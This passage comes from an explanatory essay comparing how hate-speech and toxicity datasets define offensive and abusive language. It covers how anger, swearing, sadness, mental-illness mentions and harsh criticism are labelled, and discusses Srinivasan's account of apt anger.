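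Raters also mislabelled some negative tweets as hate speech. In one, the writer used sexist slang to complain about curiosity, and raters may have thought curiosity was a person. In another, the writer asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" name of an American football team. The name is a slur, but the writer was criticising racism. Davidson and colleagues suspect that raters skimmed these tweets and picked out words that looked hateful.

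### Anger as a sign of offensiveness

*Ruddit*, the collection of Reddit comments that uses comparisons instead of yes-or-no labels, gives raters a broad list of what offensive language includes: name-calling, bullying, hurtful sarcasm, treating someone improperly, harming another person's "self-concept", "aggressive outbursts" and "showing anger and hostility". The list is explicitly incomplete, and the instructions encourage raters to follow their instincts.

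Most of these items involve doing something to another person, but anger and outbursts don't require a victim. A careful rater could read "anger and hostility" as requiring both, which would exclude anger at a broken washing machine. A rater working quickly is more likely to see the word "anger" and treat an angry comment as offensive.

Emotion also influenced which comments the raters saw. The researchers used a lexicon that gives about 20,000 English words a score from 0 to 1 for valence (how pleasant a word is) and for arousal (how excited or agitated it is). They defined the valence of a comment *c* as

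*v*(*c*) = (1/*k*) Σ *V*(*w*),

where the sum runs over the *k* words *w* in the comment whose valence *V*(*w*) is 0.25 or less. The arousal score is the same kind of average over words with an arousal of 0.75 or more. A third of the comments selected had the lowest valence scores, a third had the highest arousal scores, and the researchers drew the remaining third at random.

The formula averages only negative words, so it doesn't account for how much of a comment is negative. A comment with a single negative word with a valence of 0.05 scores lower than one with five negative words with a valence of 0.15 each, even if the rest of the first comment is cheerful. The formula also doesn't account for who is being described. "I feel worthless" and "You are worthless" get the same score if "worthless" is the only negative word in each.

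The researchers selected emotional comments because offensive comments are rare, and in pilot experiments this method found more of them. Searching for swear words would have missed many insults in clean language. But combining this selection with a definition that lists anger among the signs of offence creates a problem, because an angry comment is then more likely both to enter the collection and to receive a high score. A large number of sad or angry comments would not damage a dataset by itself, since raters could mark them as harmless and give a classifier useful counterexamples.

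The results suggest that this effect was limited. Among comments with at least four words from the lexicon, offensiveness had a correlation of −0.30 with average valence and 0.26 with average arousal. These correlations mean that valence accounts for about 9% of the variation in offensiveness, and arousal for about 7%. Insults and slurs are also unpleasant words, so some association with valence would appear even if raters had ignored anger completely. One published example complains about being voted down and ends by asking why the truth bothers so many people. It scored −0.19, slightly towards the supportive end of the scale.

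### Best-worst scoring

*Ruddit* uses best-worst scaling, in which raters see four comments and pick the most and least offensive. If a rater picks A as the most offensive and D as the least, those two choices establish the order of every pair except B and C.

Each of the 6,000 comments appeared in eight different sets, and six raters judged each set, which makes 48 judgements per comment. The score is

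*s* = (*m* − *l*)/*n*,

where raters chose the comment as most offensive *m* times and as least offensive *l* times in *n* judgements. Suppose raters choose an angry comment as most offensive 15 times and as least offensive 6 times. In the other 27 judgements they choose neither. The score is (15 − 6)/48 ≈ 0.19.

Like the paired comparisons that Jigsaw proposed, this method doesn't require raters to agree on a threshold, but they have to choose a most offensive comment even when all four are harmless. The instructions equate "most offensive" with "least supportive", which is a particular problem for comments that express sadness. For example, "I feel worthless and nothing helps any more" isn't offensive, but it is the least supportive comment in a set with a thank-you, a compliment and a piece of friendly advice.

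Each comment appeared in eight sets with different neighbours, so one unlucky combination has little effect on its score. The scores still depend on the collection as a whole. Every judgement adds one vote for "most offensive" and one for "least offensive", so if all comments receive 48 judgements, the votes cancel out and the average score is exactly 0, however offensive the collection is. A score of 0.3 means that raters found a comment more offensive than most of its neighbours, but does not show that it passed some threshold of harm.

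The ranking is reliable. When the researchers randomly split the judgements for each set into two halves and scored the comments from each half, the scores from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.88. Another group of similar raters would therefore probably produce much the same order, but people can agree on an order that partly reflects how unpleasant the comments are to read.

### Intense emotion as abuse

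Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) began by defining five kinds of inappropriate tweets in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*. Offensive language had to be an attempt to insult "a targeted individual or group". Abusive language was "strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language using profanity", which could debase "someone or something, or show intense emotion", and did not need such a target.

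Under this definition, emotional language is abusive only if it is also rude, impolite or hurtful and contains profanity, so the sad test comment is not abusive. The angry patient's comment contains both emotion and profanity, so it is abusive if a rater finds it strongly impolite. Read literally, the definition excludes "You are an idiot" because it contains no profanity, though few raters would apply the wording so strictly.

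Raters couldn't distinguish the five categories. After a first round with 300 tweets, Founta and colleagues took the 88 that raters had most consistently judged inappropriate and collected at least ten more judgements for each, usually about twenty. The raters still seldom agreed on a category, and they often used "abusive" and "offensive" for the same tweets. The researchers therefore merged the offensive, abusive and aggressive categories. They tried each of the three words as the merged category's name, got similar results and kept "abusive". They also dropped cyberbullying, which raters had rarely chosen, and kept hate speech separate.

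Agreement improved considerably with the remaining labels (abusive, hateful, normal and spam), and at least four of five raters agreed on nearly 70% of the original 300 tweets. This is a good reason for the merger, since labels are of little use if raters can't apply them consistently. But the merger also removed the distinction between a targeted insult and an emotional outburst, so the label "abusive" in the final dataset of 80,000 tweets doesn't show whether a tweet attacked anybody.

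The researchers also used negative sentiment to choose tweets. They drew 70,000 at random and added 10,000 that contained at least one offensive word and that a sentiment analysis program had scored as strongly negative. When they compared 10,000 tweets from each part, almost half of all the judgements were "abusive" or "hateful", and only a small share of these came from the random part. The added tweets were effective for finding abuse, but they were limited to those that combined offensive words with negative sentiment. The tweets were in English, but almost half of the raters were from Venezuela, which may have made emphatic swearing harder to distinguish from hostility.

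Untargeted swearing makes up more of the abusive category in a later Reddit dataset. Song, Ryu and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Comprehensive Abusiveness Detection Dataset with Multifaceted Labels from Reddit*, counted hate speech, derogatory attacks and profanity as abuse. Of the 12,607 abusive comments, 6,565 (52%) are labelled as profanity, a category for swearing with no target. In one of the paper's examples, a post reminds people to stay at home if they are ill, and a commenter swears that it's ridiculous that anyone needs the reminder. The comment is labelled "abusive" even though it supports the post and attacks nobody.

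The 52% partly reflects how Song and colleagues collected the data. They searched for possibly abusive comments with a list of offensive words, so the share of swearing would be high under many definitions. Comments that only swear count as abusive because, under Song and colleagues' rule, a non-abusive comment contains no profane words and conveys no intention to attack. The dataset also records whether each abusive comment has a target, so researchers can separate swearing from attacks, which they can't do with the merged Twitter labels.

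### Abuse as an attack

In *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020) relabelled OLID to distinguish abuse from offensive language more generally. Their dataset, AbuseEval, divides the tweets that OLID's raters had called offensive into explicit abuse, implicit abuse and tweets that are not abusive. Profanity and slurs are signs of explicit abuse and are absent from implicit abuse. Caselli and colleagues wanted to address several weaknesses of earlier labels, including how they treated the presence of a target and the need for context.

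This procedure can only make the harmful category smaller, because the new raters reviewed only the 4,640 tweets that OLID labels offensive and removed those they didn't consider abusive. That helps people who swore without attacking anyone, but it doesn't catch discriminatory tweets in polite language that OLID's raters had passed as not offensive.

Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing CAD*, built the Contextual Abuse Dataset from Reddit posts and comments. Its three categories of abuse are identity-directed, affiliation-directed and person-directed, so a rater who labels a comment abusive must also decide whom it attacks. The other categories are neutral comments, slurs that are not hateful, and counter-speech, in which someone objects to another person's abuse.

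Counter-speech is often angry and may repeat the words it condemns. Davidson's raters could choose only "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither", so they had no label for a tweet that objected to a racist team name. A separate category for counter-speech lets raters recognise strong language against abuse without calling it neutral. The category works only if raters know what a comment is answering, and Vidgen and colleagues had them label each entry in the context of its conversation thread. Experts settled the labels through group adjudication, and the dataset includes rationales for them.

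The counter-speech category covers only objections to abuse. An angry reply to a wrong but civil argument therefore doesn't qualify, and raters will label it neutral only if they see no attack on the person who made the argument.

### Vulgar but not offensive

Because raters for *AustroTox* marked vulgar passages separately from offensiveness, its comments fall into four groups:

| | Vulgar | Not vulgar |
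|---|---|---|
| **Offensive** | 1,106 | 712 |
| **Not offensive** | 437 | 2,307 |

Of the 1,543 vulgar comments, 437 (28%) were not offensive, while 712 of the offensive comments (39%) contained nothing vulgar. A search for vulgar words would have wrongly flagged the first group and missed the second. The first group shows that raters can notice coarse language without treating it as an attack. Under OLID's definition, any of those 437 comments that contained actual profanity would have been offensive. These proportions don't describe the newspaper forum as a whole, because the researchers deliberately included many comments with high Perspective scores.

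*AustroTox* leaves less room for criticism. It defines a comment as offensive if it disparages people, groups or "other entities", or if it incites hatred or violence. Under the guidelines, an insult has a "recognisable goal of disparaging" its object, which can be anything. In the worked examples, calling a regulation "stupid" and saying that a government's actions "are a disaster" both count as insults, while calling a football match "pretty weak" does not. The comment about the government also contains a vulgar taunt, which may have influenced the label. Still, a rater could easily conclude from these examples that harsh words about an institution are offensive.

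Raters often disagreed (alpha = 0.49), so the voting rule, which leans towards "offensive", mattered a good deal. Three of five votes were enough to label a comment offensive, but the researchers discarded comments that only three raters judged harmless. A harsh comment that narrowly divided the raters could therefore enter the dataset only as offensive. As a result, the harmless examples available for training a classifier include fewer borderline comments than the raters judged harmless.

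### One word, several meanings

*Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) compares definitions from 23 papers. Some of the most surprising variation was in the definitions of "abusive". In two German competitions, abuse meant ascribing to someone a social identity that the majority looks down on. In another dataset, an abusive tweet was one that sounded dangerous. Neither definition resembles the Twitter definition based on profanity and intense emotion, and the angry patient's comment would not be abusive under either of them.

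Researchers also disagree about which terms are broader. Some describe toxicity as a type of offensive speech, others say the reverse, and a third group treats "offensive" and "abusive" as synonyms. If someone combines these datasets because the labels match, the same kind of comment may be labeled harmful in one part and harmless in another.

The examples in the papers overlap more than the definitions suggest. Pachinger and colleagues found that many kinds of comments, such as insults and profanity, appear as examples of more than one term. They also note that most of the computer science papers they read never mention incivility, though communication researchers had been studying much the same comments under that name. They advise consulting the literature on all four terms and writing exact working definitions.

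Their comparison covers a selection of prominent papers, not a systematic review, and contains at least one error. It lists "targets disadvantaged social groups in a potentially harmful manner" as Davidson and colleagues' definition of offensive language. In the original paper, this describes hate speech, which the researchers were trying to distinguish from offensive language. Even a careful comparison can mix up the two terms, which supports the case for writing definitions out in full.

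### Four schemes and the six test comments

The table applies four of the schemes to the test comments. "Abusive" in the second column follows the definition that mentions intense emotion.

| Comment | Zampieri and colleagues | Founta and colleagues | Vidgen and colleagues | *AustroTox* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | offensive, untargeted | probably abusive | neutral | not offensive, but vulgar |
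| Sadness | not offensive | normal | neutral | not offensive |
| Criticism | probably not offensive | normal | neutral | uncertain |
| Harsh but fair judgement | uncertain | probably normal | uncertain | probably offensive |
| Insult | offensive, individual | probably abusive | person-directed abuse | offensive, individual |
| Polite exclusion | uncertain | possibly hateful | probably identity-directed abuse | probably offensive, group |

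The schemes differ most clearly on the angry patient's comment. Its swear word makes it offensive in OLID, and the swearing and fury together probably make it abusive under the Twitter scheme. In *AustroTox*, a rater can mark "fucking" as vulgar and still decide that the patient isn't disparaging anyone. One of its examples of a harmless comment uses a vulgar abbreviation to express exasperated disbelief that a ministry had paid for something.

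Criticism of the article is a problem mainly for *AustroTox*, because the "other entities" in its definition could include an article. "Badly researched" is closer to "pretty weak" than to "stupid", so a rater who compares it with the worked examples may label it non-toxic. The judgement on the minister is harsher and concerns a person. A rater could well decide that "unfit for office" is meant to disparage the minister, and the guidelines make no exception for true judgements. The comment is less likely to be flagged under the Twitter definition, but only because it contains no profanity.

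OLID includes "veiled" offence, so a rater could label the comment that politely excludes people from one country as a targeted insult against a group, even though it contains no obvious profanity, insult or threat. The Twitter hate speech definition covers language "intended to be derogatory" because of ethnic origin, so raters must guess the writer's intention. In the Contextual Abuse Dataset, raters can begin with the target, which is plain in this comment.

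*Ruddit* produces a ranking, so it doesn't fit in the table. The insult should score highest of the six, and the phrase "showing anger and hostility" gives raters a reason to rank the patient's anger above the criticism. The sad comment might rank near the middle, since it is neither offensive nor supportive. The polite exclusion's rank depends on whether raters judge its tone or its proposal.

### What a target requirement protects

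If a definition of abuse requires a victim, a comment that attacks nobody can't be abusive. This simple requirement protects the angry patient, whose comment is about a cancelled appointment, and the sad writer, whose only possible target is themselves. Raters can also tell from the comment itself whether someone is being attacked, so they don't have to estimate how much anger is too much.

How well a target requirement protects negative sentiment depends on what counts as a target. In OLID, a target can be a situation or an organisation, and in *AustroTox* it can be a regulation. If a patient wrote that a clinic was a disgrace, raters using either scheme could label this a targeted insult. A definition that accepts only people and groups of people as targets would exclude the complaint, although a rater could still treat the clinic's staff as a group.

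If a definition requires both a target and an attack, a comment about a cancelled appointment is not abusive, because it has no target. Judgements of people always have one. For "The minister lied to parliament twice and is unfit for office", the label therefore depends on what raters count as an attack. If they count any severe verdict, all severe criticism of a named person becomes abuse. The Wikipedia question about personal attacks also left the meaning of "attack" open, and some criteria for personal attacks include accusing someone of a fallacy.

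A target requirement is also hard to apply. Song's raters agreed reasonably well on whether a comment was abusive (kappa 0.69), but less well on whether it had a target (0.47). Some of this gap may come from the different mix of answers to the two questions. But the Twitter labels also suggest that the requirement is hard to apply, because raters used definitions with and without it interchangeably. It is also unclear what many comments refer to. "This is fucking useless", written below an answer to a question, could refer to the answer, the person who gave it or the whole discussion.

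To protect fair judgements, a guideline therefore also has to distinguish attacking people from assessing what they have done. The *AustroTox* phrase "recognisable goal of disparaging" helps, since someone can call for a minister's resignation to hold the minister to account rather than to disparage them. But a rater has to infer the goal from a single comment, and the minister's supporters and opponents will probably infer different goals.

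## Anger and sadness: strong feeling that attacks nobody

A patient who swears about a cancelled appointment isn't attacking anyone, and neither is someone who writes that nothing helps any more. If raters call such comments toxic, or a classifier gives them high toxicity scores, they must be reacting to something other than an attack. The evidence points mainly to swear words in angry comments, while the clearest evidence on sad comments concerns words for mental illness.

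### Anger at situations, acts and people

A rater can usually tell whether an angry comment condemns a situation, an act or a person. A traveller stuck in a snowstorm is angry at a situation. A writer who is angry that somebody deleted their article without warning is objecting to an act, and may still think well of that person. Someone who writes "I can't stand you" is angry at a person. These categories overlap, because most infuriating situations involve somebody's act. In the angry test comment, for example, somebody at the clinic must have cancelled the appointment.

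An emotion label may not show whether a text attacks anyone. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion datasets in 28 languages, includes a prompt for a language model to judge whether a text contains anger. The examples with the answer "yes" include a person who has just shut a finger in a car door, a passenger without enough legroom and the remark "Either way that idiot is gone". Only the remark insults anyone. A researcher would have to add a question about the target to separate complaints from attacks.

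Without that question, a correlation between anger and toxicity is hard to interpret. Suppose 60 of 100 angry comments insult someone, and raters call exactly those 60 toxic, along with 5 of 100 calm comments. The correlation between the two labels (the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1) is

(60 × 95 − 40 × 5) / √(100 × 100 × 65 × 135) ≈ 0.59,

although the raters let every harmless angry comment pass. If they had missed 20 of the insults and flagged 20 harmless complaints instead, the correlation would be exactly the same.

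Some recent datasets label both emotion and harmful language. *Detecting Hope, Hate, and Emotion in Arabic Textual Speech and Multi-modal Memes* (2025) uses 8,515 Arabic texts, each with one of twelve emotion labels and a yes-or-no label for offensive language. Anger and sadness are separate labels, so a cross-table would show how often texts of each kind are labeled offensive. However, allowing only one emotion label per text hides mixtures such as angry grief.

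The Icelandic blog comments are less suitable because probably few of them have human labels for both anger and toxicity. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues collected 19,301 human labels for 12,232 comments across 25 tasks, or about 1.6 labels per comment. GPT-4o mini's ratings, on a five-point scale, could be used to calculate a correlation between anger and toxicity for the whole collection, but it would reflect the model's ratings rather than people's judgments.

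### Swearing as a stand-in for anger

*Ruddit*'s guidelines name anger as a sign of offensiveness, but few others do. Anger more often affects the labels through swear words. In Jigsaw's 2018 competition data, the comment "I don't fucking understand" has the labels "toxic" and "obscene", but not those for severe toxicity, threat, insult or identity attack. The swear word is the most likely reason for the toxic label, because without it the comment only admits confusion.

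A crude outburst about a school has the same two labels plus an insult label. So does a cheerful appeal to colleagues who are "lazy as fuck" to get some work done, which ends with a laughing emoticon. Swearing can express anger, pain, affection or high spirits, so a rater who treats it as a sign of hostility will misjudge some of these comments.

Swearing does not always lead to a toxic label. In one long complaint, labelled "obscene" but not "toxic", the writer accuses somebody of spotting a few words and making "a snap judgement". Searching for harmless anger by selecting toxic comments without an insult label would also return some real insults. For example, a complaint about a deleted article ends by calling the person responsible a "dumbass", yet it has the toxic label and no insult label. These comments show that raters sometimes called harmless swearing toxic, but there are too few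 of them to tell how often.

### Which raters object to swearing

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested how raters' beliefs affect their judgements of swearing. They recruited 641 Americans, of whom 85% were white and 13% Black, and 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. Each participant rated the same 15 posts: five with vulgar language, five in African American English and five with anti-Black content. Each post had only one of these characteristics, and the vulgar posts contained no slurs.

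Only one of the five vulgar posts is a real complaint: "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt". Another writer is delighted that his girlfriend knows the family jokes, and a third hopes that a television villain will lose. None of the five attacks anyone in the conversation.

The researchers didn't define toxicity, because they wanted to know how readers perceived the posts. Participants rated how "toxic/hateful/disrespectful or offensive" each post seemed to them, and how much it could seem that way "to anyone". The offensiveness score was the average of the two ratings. Participants then completed questionnaires about their attitudes. The table shows how strongly some of these attitudes correlated with the scores.

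| Rater's attitude | Vulgar posts | Anti-Black posts |
|---|---|---|
| Traditionalism | 0.25 | −0.21 |
| Conservative politics | 0.17 | −0.37 |
| Language purism | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | not significant | 0.45 |
| Empathy | not significant | 0.29 |

Traditionalism here means valuing obedience, self-restraint, customs and respect for elders. Language purism includes a dislike of simple errors in grammar and spelling. Participants with these attitudes tended to rate harmless swearing as more offensive and racist posts as less offensive. Those who believed that offensive language harms minorities rated the racist posts as more offensive, but the researchers found no such relationship for swearing. The ratings of swearing therefore seem to reflect ideas about proper behaviour more than concern about harm.

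The effects are small. Even traditionalism accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings of vulgar posts (0.252² ≈ 0.064). The correlations also pool all five posts, four of which aren't complaints, so they show who objects to swear words, not who objects to anger.

Answers to the questions about "you" and "anyone" correlated less strongly for vulgar posts (0.70) than for anti-Black posts (0.75) or posts in African American English (0.77). Some participants may have found swearing harmless but expected others to mind it. If a definition of toxicity depends on whether "someone" might leave a discussion, such raters have a reason to call vulgar posts toxic.

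In a second study, 173 participants rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with about six raters per post. Conservative and traditionalist participants gave higher offensiveness ratings to posts in African American English, some of which contained vulgar words. Sap and colleagues suggest that people who don't speak the dialect may mistake some of its ordinary words for obscenities. If so, a guideline that treats swearing as a sign of toxicity affects some groups of speakers more than others, even when they express the same feelings. The researchers recommend reporting raters' attitudes along with the data and collecting ratings of vulgar language from people who vary in traditionalism.

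### When anger is fitting

These ratings don't consider whether a person has a good reason to be angry. Amia Srinivasan, a philosopher at Oxford, developed an influential account of justified anger from a debate at the Cambridge Union in 1965. The writer James Baldwin spoke there about the injustice that Black Americans suffered. His opponent, the conservative William F. Buckley, agreed that there was injustice but warned that anger would lead to confrontation. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, calls this kind of warning the "counterproductivity critique". She grants for the sake of argument that anger usually makes things worse, then argues as follows:

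1. Anger presents something as a moral violation. If I am disappointed that a friend betrayed me, I wish it hadn't happened. If I am angry, I imply that the friend shouldn't have done it.
2. Anger is apt, or fitting, only if the violation is genuine. The angry person must also know about it, be angry because of it and be angry in proportion to it.
3. These conditions don't depend on what the anger leads to, so anger can be apt and still make things worse.
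4. Apt anger has a value of its own, because it is a way of appreciating injustice and calling on others to do the same.
5. When anger is apt but counterproductive, there are therefore good reasons both for and against it. A critic who says that people should never get angry in such cases has to explain why the consequences always matter more.

Srinivasan supports the third step with the example of an unfaithful lover who says "you shouldn't get angry because it's just going to make me cheat more". The prediction may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the lover deserves the anger. Changing the subject also gives the other person a second reason to be angry.

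The fourth step is the easiest to doubt. A sceptic would say that someone who fights injustice effectively without feeling angry about it lacks nothing important. Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty and argues that the same scepticism would threaten the value of truth and knowledge. The sceptic's position may therefore have an unwelcome consequence, but this doesn't prove the point about anger, because one can value knowledge for its own sake without valuing anger in the same way.

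She accepts that people may sometimes do best to give up their anger, but considers this a real sacrifice. When injustice forces people to choose between apt anger and their own interests, she calls the choice itself an "affective injustice".

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that anger involves a wish for the offender to suffer, which is either pointless or morally suspect. Srinivasan replies that an angry person may only want the offender to recognise the wrong. *Reframing Affective Injustice* makes a broader objection. It accepts that anger may be permissible and even useful, but doubts that it can be apt, since anger can align with a good cause and still lead a person astray.

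Another critic might allow people to feel angry but not to show it. This objection matters most for comment moderation, where raters can see only what somebody has written. In *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2026), an interview about the original paper, Srinivasan answers that expressing anger, for example by raising one's voice, is part of being angry, and that people need training to separate the two. Her answer is more convincing for a face-to-face argument than for a typed comment, which the writer can revise before posting. The angry patient could delete "fucking" and still be furious. However, Srinivasan also applies her argument to deliberate political rhetoric, and for some writers strong words may well be part of being angry.

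### Effect or fittingness

The same words can be toxic under a definition based on effect but not under one based on fittingness, or vice versa. The table shows the angry test comment, "The clinic cancelled on me again and I am fucking furious", in different circumstances.

| Circumstances | Likely to make readers leave? | Fitting? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic cancelled for no good reason, and other patients read the comment | no | yes |
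| The clinic cancelled for no good reason, and its exhausted staff read the comment | perhaps | yes |
| The patient invented the cancellation, and other patients read the comment | no | no |

Raters need to know the audience to judge a comment's effect, and the facts to judge whether its anger is fitting. Those who see only the comment know little about either. They can imagine an audience, but if the comment is about a clinic that cancelled, they can't tell whether the clinic had a good reason.

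Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds Srinivasan's argument persuasive but points out that judging whether anger is apt also requires an independent theory of morality. Raters with different moral views would disagree about which acts are wrong, even if they knew all the facts. In the interview with Law, Srinivasan stresses that not all anger is apt. Her example is people whose economic hardship is real but who direct their anger at migrants and minorities instead of those responsible. A rater would then have to judge separately whether the writer has a genuine grievance and whether the anger is aimed at the right people.

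An exception for apt anger would also be too narrow. On Srinivasan's account, anger at a mosquito isn't apt, because a mosquito commits no moral violation. Yet swearing about the bites is harmless. Anger at a situation should be exempt as long as the comment attacks nobody. Whether the anger is apt matters when a writer condemns an act or a person.

A moderator can reply that only a comment's effect matters, because moderators have to keep discussions going, not decide who has been wronged. A furious comment may be entirely justified and still start a fight that drives people away, which is a good practical reason to remove it or ask the writer to rephrase it. Srinivasan's argument doesn't rule this out. She claims only that someone who puts consequences first has to justify doing so, and a moderator trying to protect a discussion may be able to.

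A moderator who judges comments only by their effects should also count the effects of removing them. Removing a justified complaint may drive away its author and discourage others with the same experience. A comment's effect also depends on its readers. If they tolerate anger from some people but leave when others express it, a definition based on effect will label the second group's comments toxic because of the readers' prejudice. Srinivasan makes a similar point about the counterproductivity critique of anger, which treats hostile reactions as fixed although people could react differently. The word "toxic" also sounds like a judgment of the comment itself. A note such as "removed because the thread was getting heated" would describe the moderator's reason more accurately, without implying that the writer had done anything wrong.

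### Despair and the readers who leave

Srinivasan mentions in a footnote that sadness, hopelessness and despair can also be apt but counterproductive. Someone whose child has died has good reason to despair, but saying so in public may make other people withdraw. Some readers won't know how to reply, and others may be depressed too and close the page to protect themselves.

A definition that considered only whether people leave a discussion could count a bereaved parent's post as toxic. Jigsaw's public definition rules this out, but its rating form doesn't. Whether a sad post drives people away also depends on where it appears. Members of a support group may expect such a post and write back, while on a recipe website it might end the conversation. A rater thinking about who might leave can easily forget the post's author, who is likely to leave if the post is deleted.

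### Disclosing self-harm and encouraging it

Jigsaw's rating form counts encouraging another person to self-harm as a threat, but not disclosing one's own self-harm. This distinction is sensible, because someone who discloses self-harm is describing a danger to themselves, not creating one for someone else. But the form has no question for recording that a writer may need help. None of the six labels in the 2018 competition data is for self-harm either, so a rater worried about a despairing writer could express this only by marking the comment as toxic or as a threat.

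The distinction is harder to apply when the same sentence expresses distress and could encourage harm. A member of a support group might write that self-harm is the only thing that brings relief. This is a confession, but a vulnerable reader could take it as a recommendation. A single toxicity label would not distinguish writers who are in danger from writers who endanger others, so guidelines could ask annotators separately whether the comment urges, teaches or praises self-harm and whether the writer seems to be at risk. A "yes" to the second question could lead to an offer of help, whatever the answer to the first.

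### Mental illness in toxicity scores

A comment about depression can also receive a high toxicity score because of the subject alone. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, gave Perspective API simple sentences that expressed no hostility:

| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| I am a tall person. | 0.03 |
| I am a person. | 0.08 |
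| I am a blind person. | 0.39 |
| I am a deaf person. | 0.44 |
| I am a person with mental illness. | 0.62 |
| I will fight for people. | 0.14 |
| I will fight for people with mental illnesses. | 0.54 |

Jigsaw has since retrained the model that produced these scores, so they don't describe the current version. They also come from unusually short sentences, in which one phrase can have a large influence. To test longer texts, the researchers took 1,000 sentences from Reddit, replaced "he" or "she" with one of 56 phrases for people with disabilities, and measured how much the score changed. Phrases that advocacy and professional organisations recommend, such as "a person with depression", raised the toxicity score by 0.007 on average. Phrases that these organisations advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. For some types of disability, the recommended phrases raised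 the score by more than their overall average.

The researchers did the same with Google's sentiment model, which scores a text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Many of the recommended phrases lowered a sentence's score. They also used BERT, a language model that many classifiers of the time were built on, to complete sentences about people. For most of the disability phrases, it produced negative words more often than it did for people in general.

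The training data are a likely explanation. In a part of Civil Comments labelled for identity, 4,889 comments mentioned psychiatric or mental illness. Raters had labelled 1,030 of these (21%) as toxic, compared with 8% of the whole collection. Some probably used a diagnosis as an insult. Others may have been harsh comments on grim subjects, because "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" were among the words most typical of comments that mentioned mental illness. "Help" and "treatment" were also typical. The higher share of toxic comments doesn't explain these associations, because the word comparison used equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments in both groups.

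A classifier trained on such data can associate an illness with toxicity even though nearly four out of five comments that mention it are harmless. Hutchinson and colleagues explain that a website might then delete harmless posts automatically, delay them for a moderator's approval, or ask the people writing them to reconsider their wording. In the last case, someone who writes "I have depression" would get a warning intended for people who insult others.

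Later tests found similar problems. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021) used 1,126 test sentences on four sentiment tools and two toxicity models trained for Jigsaw's competitions, and all six showed a negative bias when a sentence mentioned disability. *Automated Ableism* (2023) also tested four sentiment services and two toxicity tools, and found that some sentences scored as negative merely because they contained a term for a disability. These studies tested the effect of mentioning a condition, so they are weaker evidence about the sad test comment, "I feel worthless and nothing helps any more", which doesn't mention one.

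### Stigma that toxicity scores miss

Toxicity classifiers give high scores to harmless mentions of mental illness, but they may not be good at detecting contempt for people who have one. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) published 470 texts from American news and Reddit that each mention one of six conditions: ADHD, alcoholism, autism, borderline personality disorder, depression or schizophrenia. Psychology professors and doctoral students judged 87 of the texts to contain stigma, which includes fear, blame, condescension and a wish to keep people at a distance.

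The researchers scored the texts with Unbiased Toxic RoBERTa, one of the Detoxify models trained on Jigsaw's data. The scores had an AUC of 0.60, so a randomly chosen text with stigma had about a 60% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Random scores would give 50%. The correlation between toxicity and stigma was only 0.064 and not statistically significant. Classifiers for negative sentiment and hate speech didn't reliably identify stigma either. These tools can miss stigma because a text can be prejudiced without containing an insult or swear word. In one such text, the writer worries that a woman with a history of alcohol problems would distress the children and wants her kept away from the family.

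A low toxicity score is sometimes correct, however. In 15 of the 87 texts, the only stigma is perceived or experienced, as when a person reports that others avoid them. An overlapping group of 24 texts contains self-stigma, such as a writer's "shame and guilt" about alcoholism. In both kinds of text the writer isn't attacking anyone, so a toxicity classifier should give them a low score. The AUC would probably have been higher if the researchers had counted only contempt for other people.

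Baes and colleagues also asked language models to identify the stigma, and the models often mistook bleak content for prejudice. Some, for example, flagged a question about whether cannabis could lead to schizophrenia. Given only a definition of stigma, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 102 texts and missed 40 that displayed stigma. When the researchers added examples and the rules the human raters had used, it wrongly flagged 47 and missed 56. Much of the work on those rules had gone into distinguishing texts that display stigma from texts that merely discuss it.

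The results for depression show the same trade-off in a very small sample, where only 4 of the 79 texts contained stigma. With no definition, examples or rules, Sonnet flagged 16 texts, including all four with stigma and 12 without it. With the full instructions, it flagged only two, one of them correctly, and missed the other three texts with stigma. These counts for Sonnet are calculated from the published rates. The researchers warn against using their benchmark alone for moderation, partly because automatic detection can flag people who disclose an illness or describe how others have treated them.

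## Criticism and harsh but fair judgement

Criticism always has a target, usually something that somebody made or did, whereas anger and sadness can be expressed without one. A guideline therefore can't rely on the presence of a target to tell harsh criticism from abuse. The difficulty is clear in peer review, where researchers judge one another's papers before publication, and in code review, where programmers check a colleague's changes before adding them to a shared program. Both often require people to say that somebody's work isn't good enough.

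### A work, an act and a character

Criticism of a historian can target her work ("The book's death toll is wrong"), an act ("She left out the archive that contradicts her") or her character ("She is dishonest"). Anyone with the right sources can check the death toll. To judge the omission, a reader must also find out what the historian had seen when she wrote the book. The charge of dishonesty, which is the most likely to hurt, needs even more evidence because honest people sometimes leave things out.

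Real comments mix these kinds of criticism. In the test comment about the minister, "lied to parliament twice" describes an act, while "unfit for office" judges the person. That judgement is limited to fitness for one job, and the comment gives the reason for it. Someone could write "The minister is scum" in response to the same two lies, but that would condemn the whole person without giving a reason.

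*Dummy Grandpa, do you know anything?* (2022), a study of personal attacks in comment threads, told its raters that an ad hominem argument is often an attack on "someone's character or motive" instead of an attempt to address the reasoning. This distinction works well in a debate, where there is reasoning to address. It is less useful when the target is a minister who hasn't argued anything in the thread. When the question is whether someone should keep a public office, that person's honesty is the subject of the discussion.

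### What a rater would need to know

The comment "This surgeon's complication rate is a disgrace" may be a fair warning or a slander. To decide, a rater needs the facts, including the rate itself, and a standard to judge it by, because a rate that is alarming for a routine operation may be excellent for a dangerous one. The rater also needs context, such as whether the surgeon takes patients whom other hospitals refuse.

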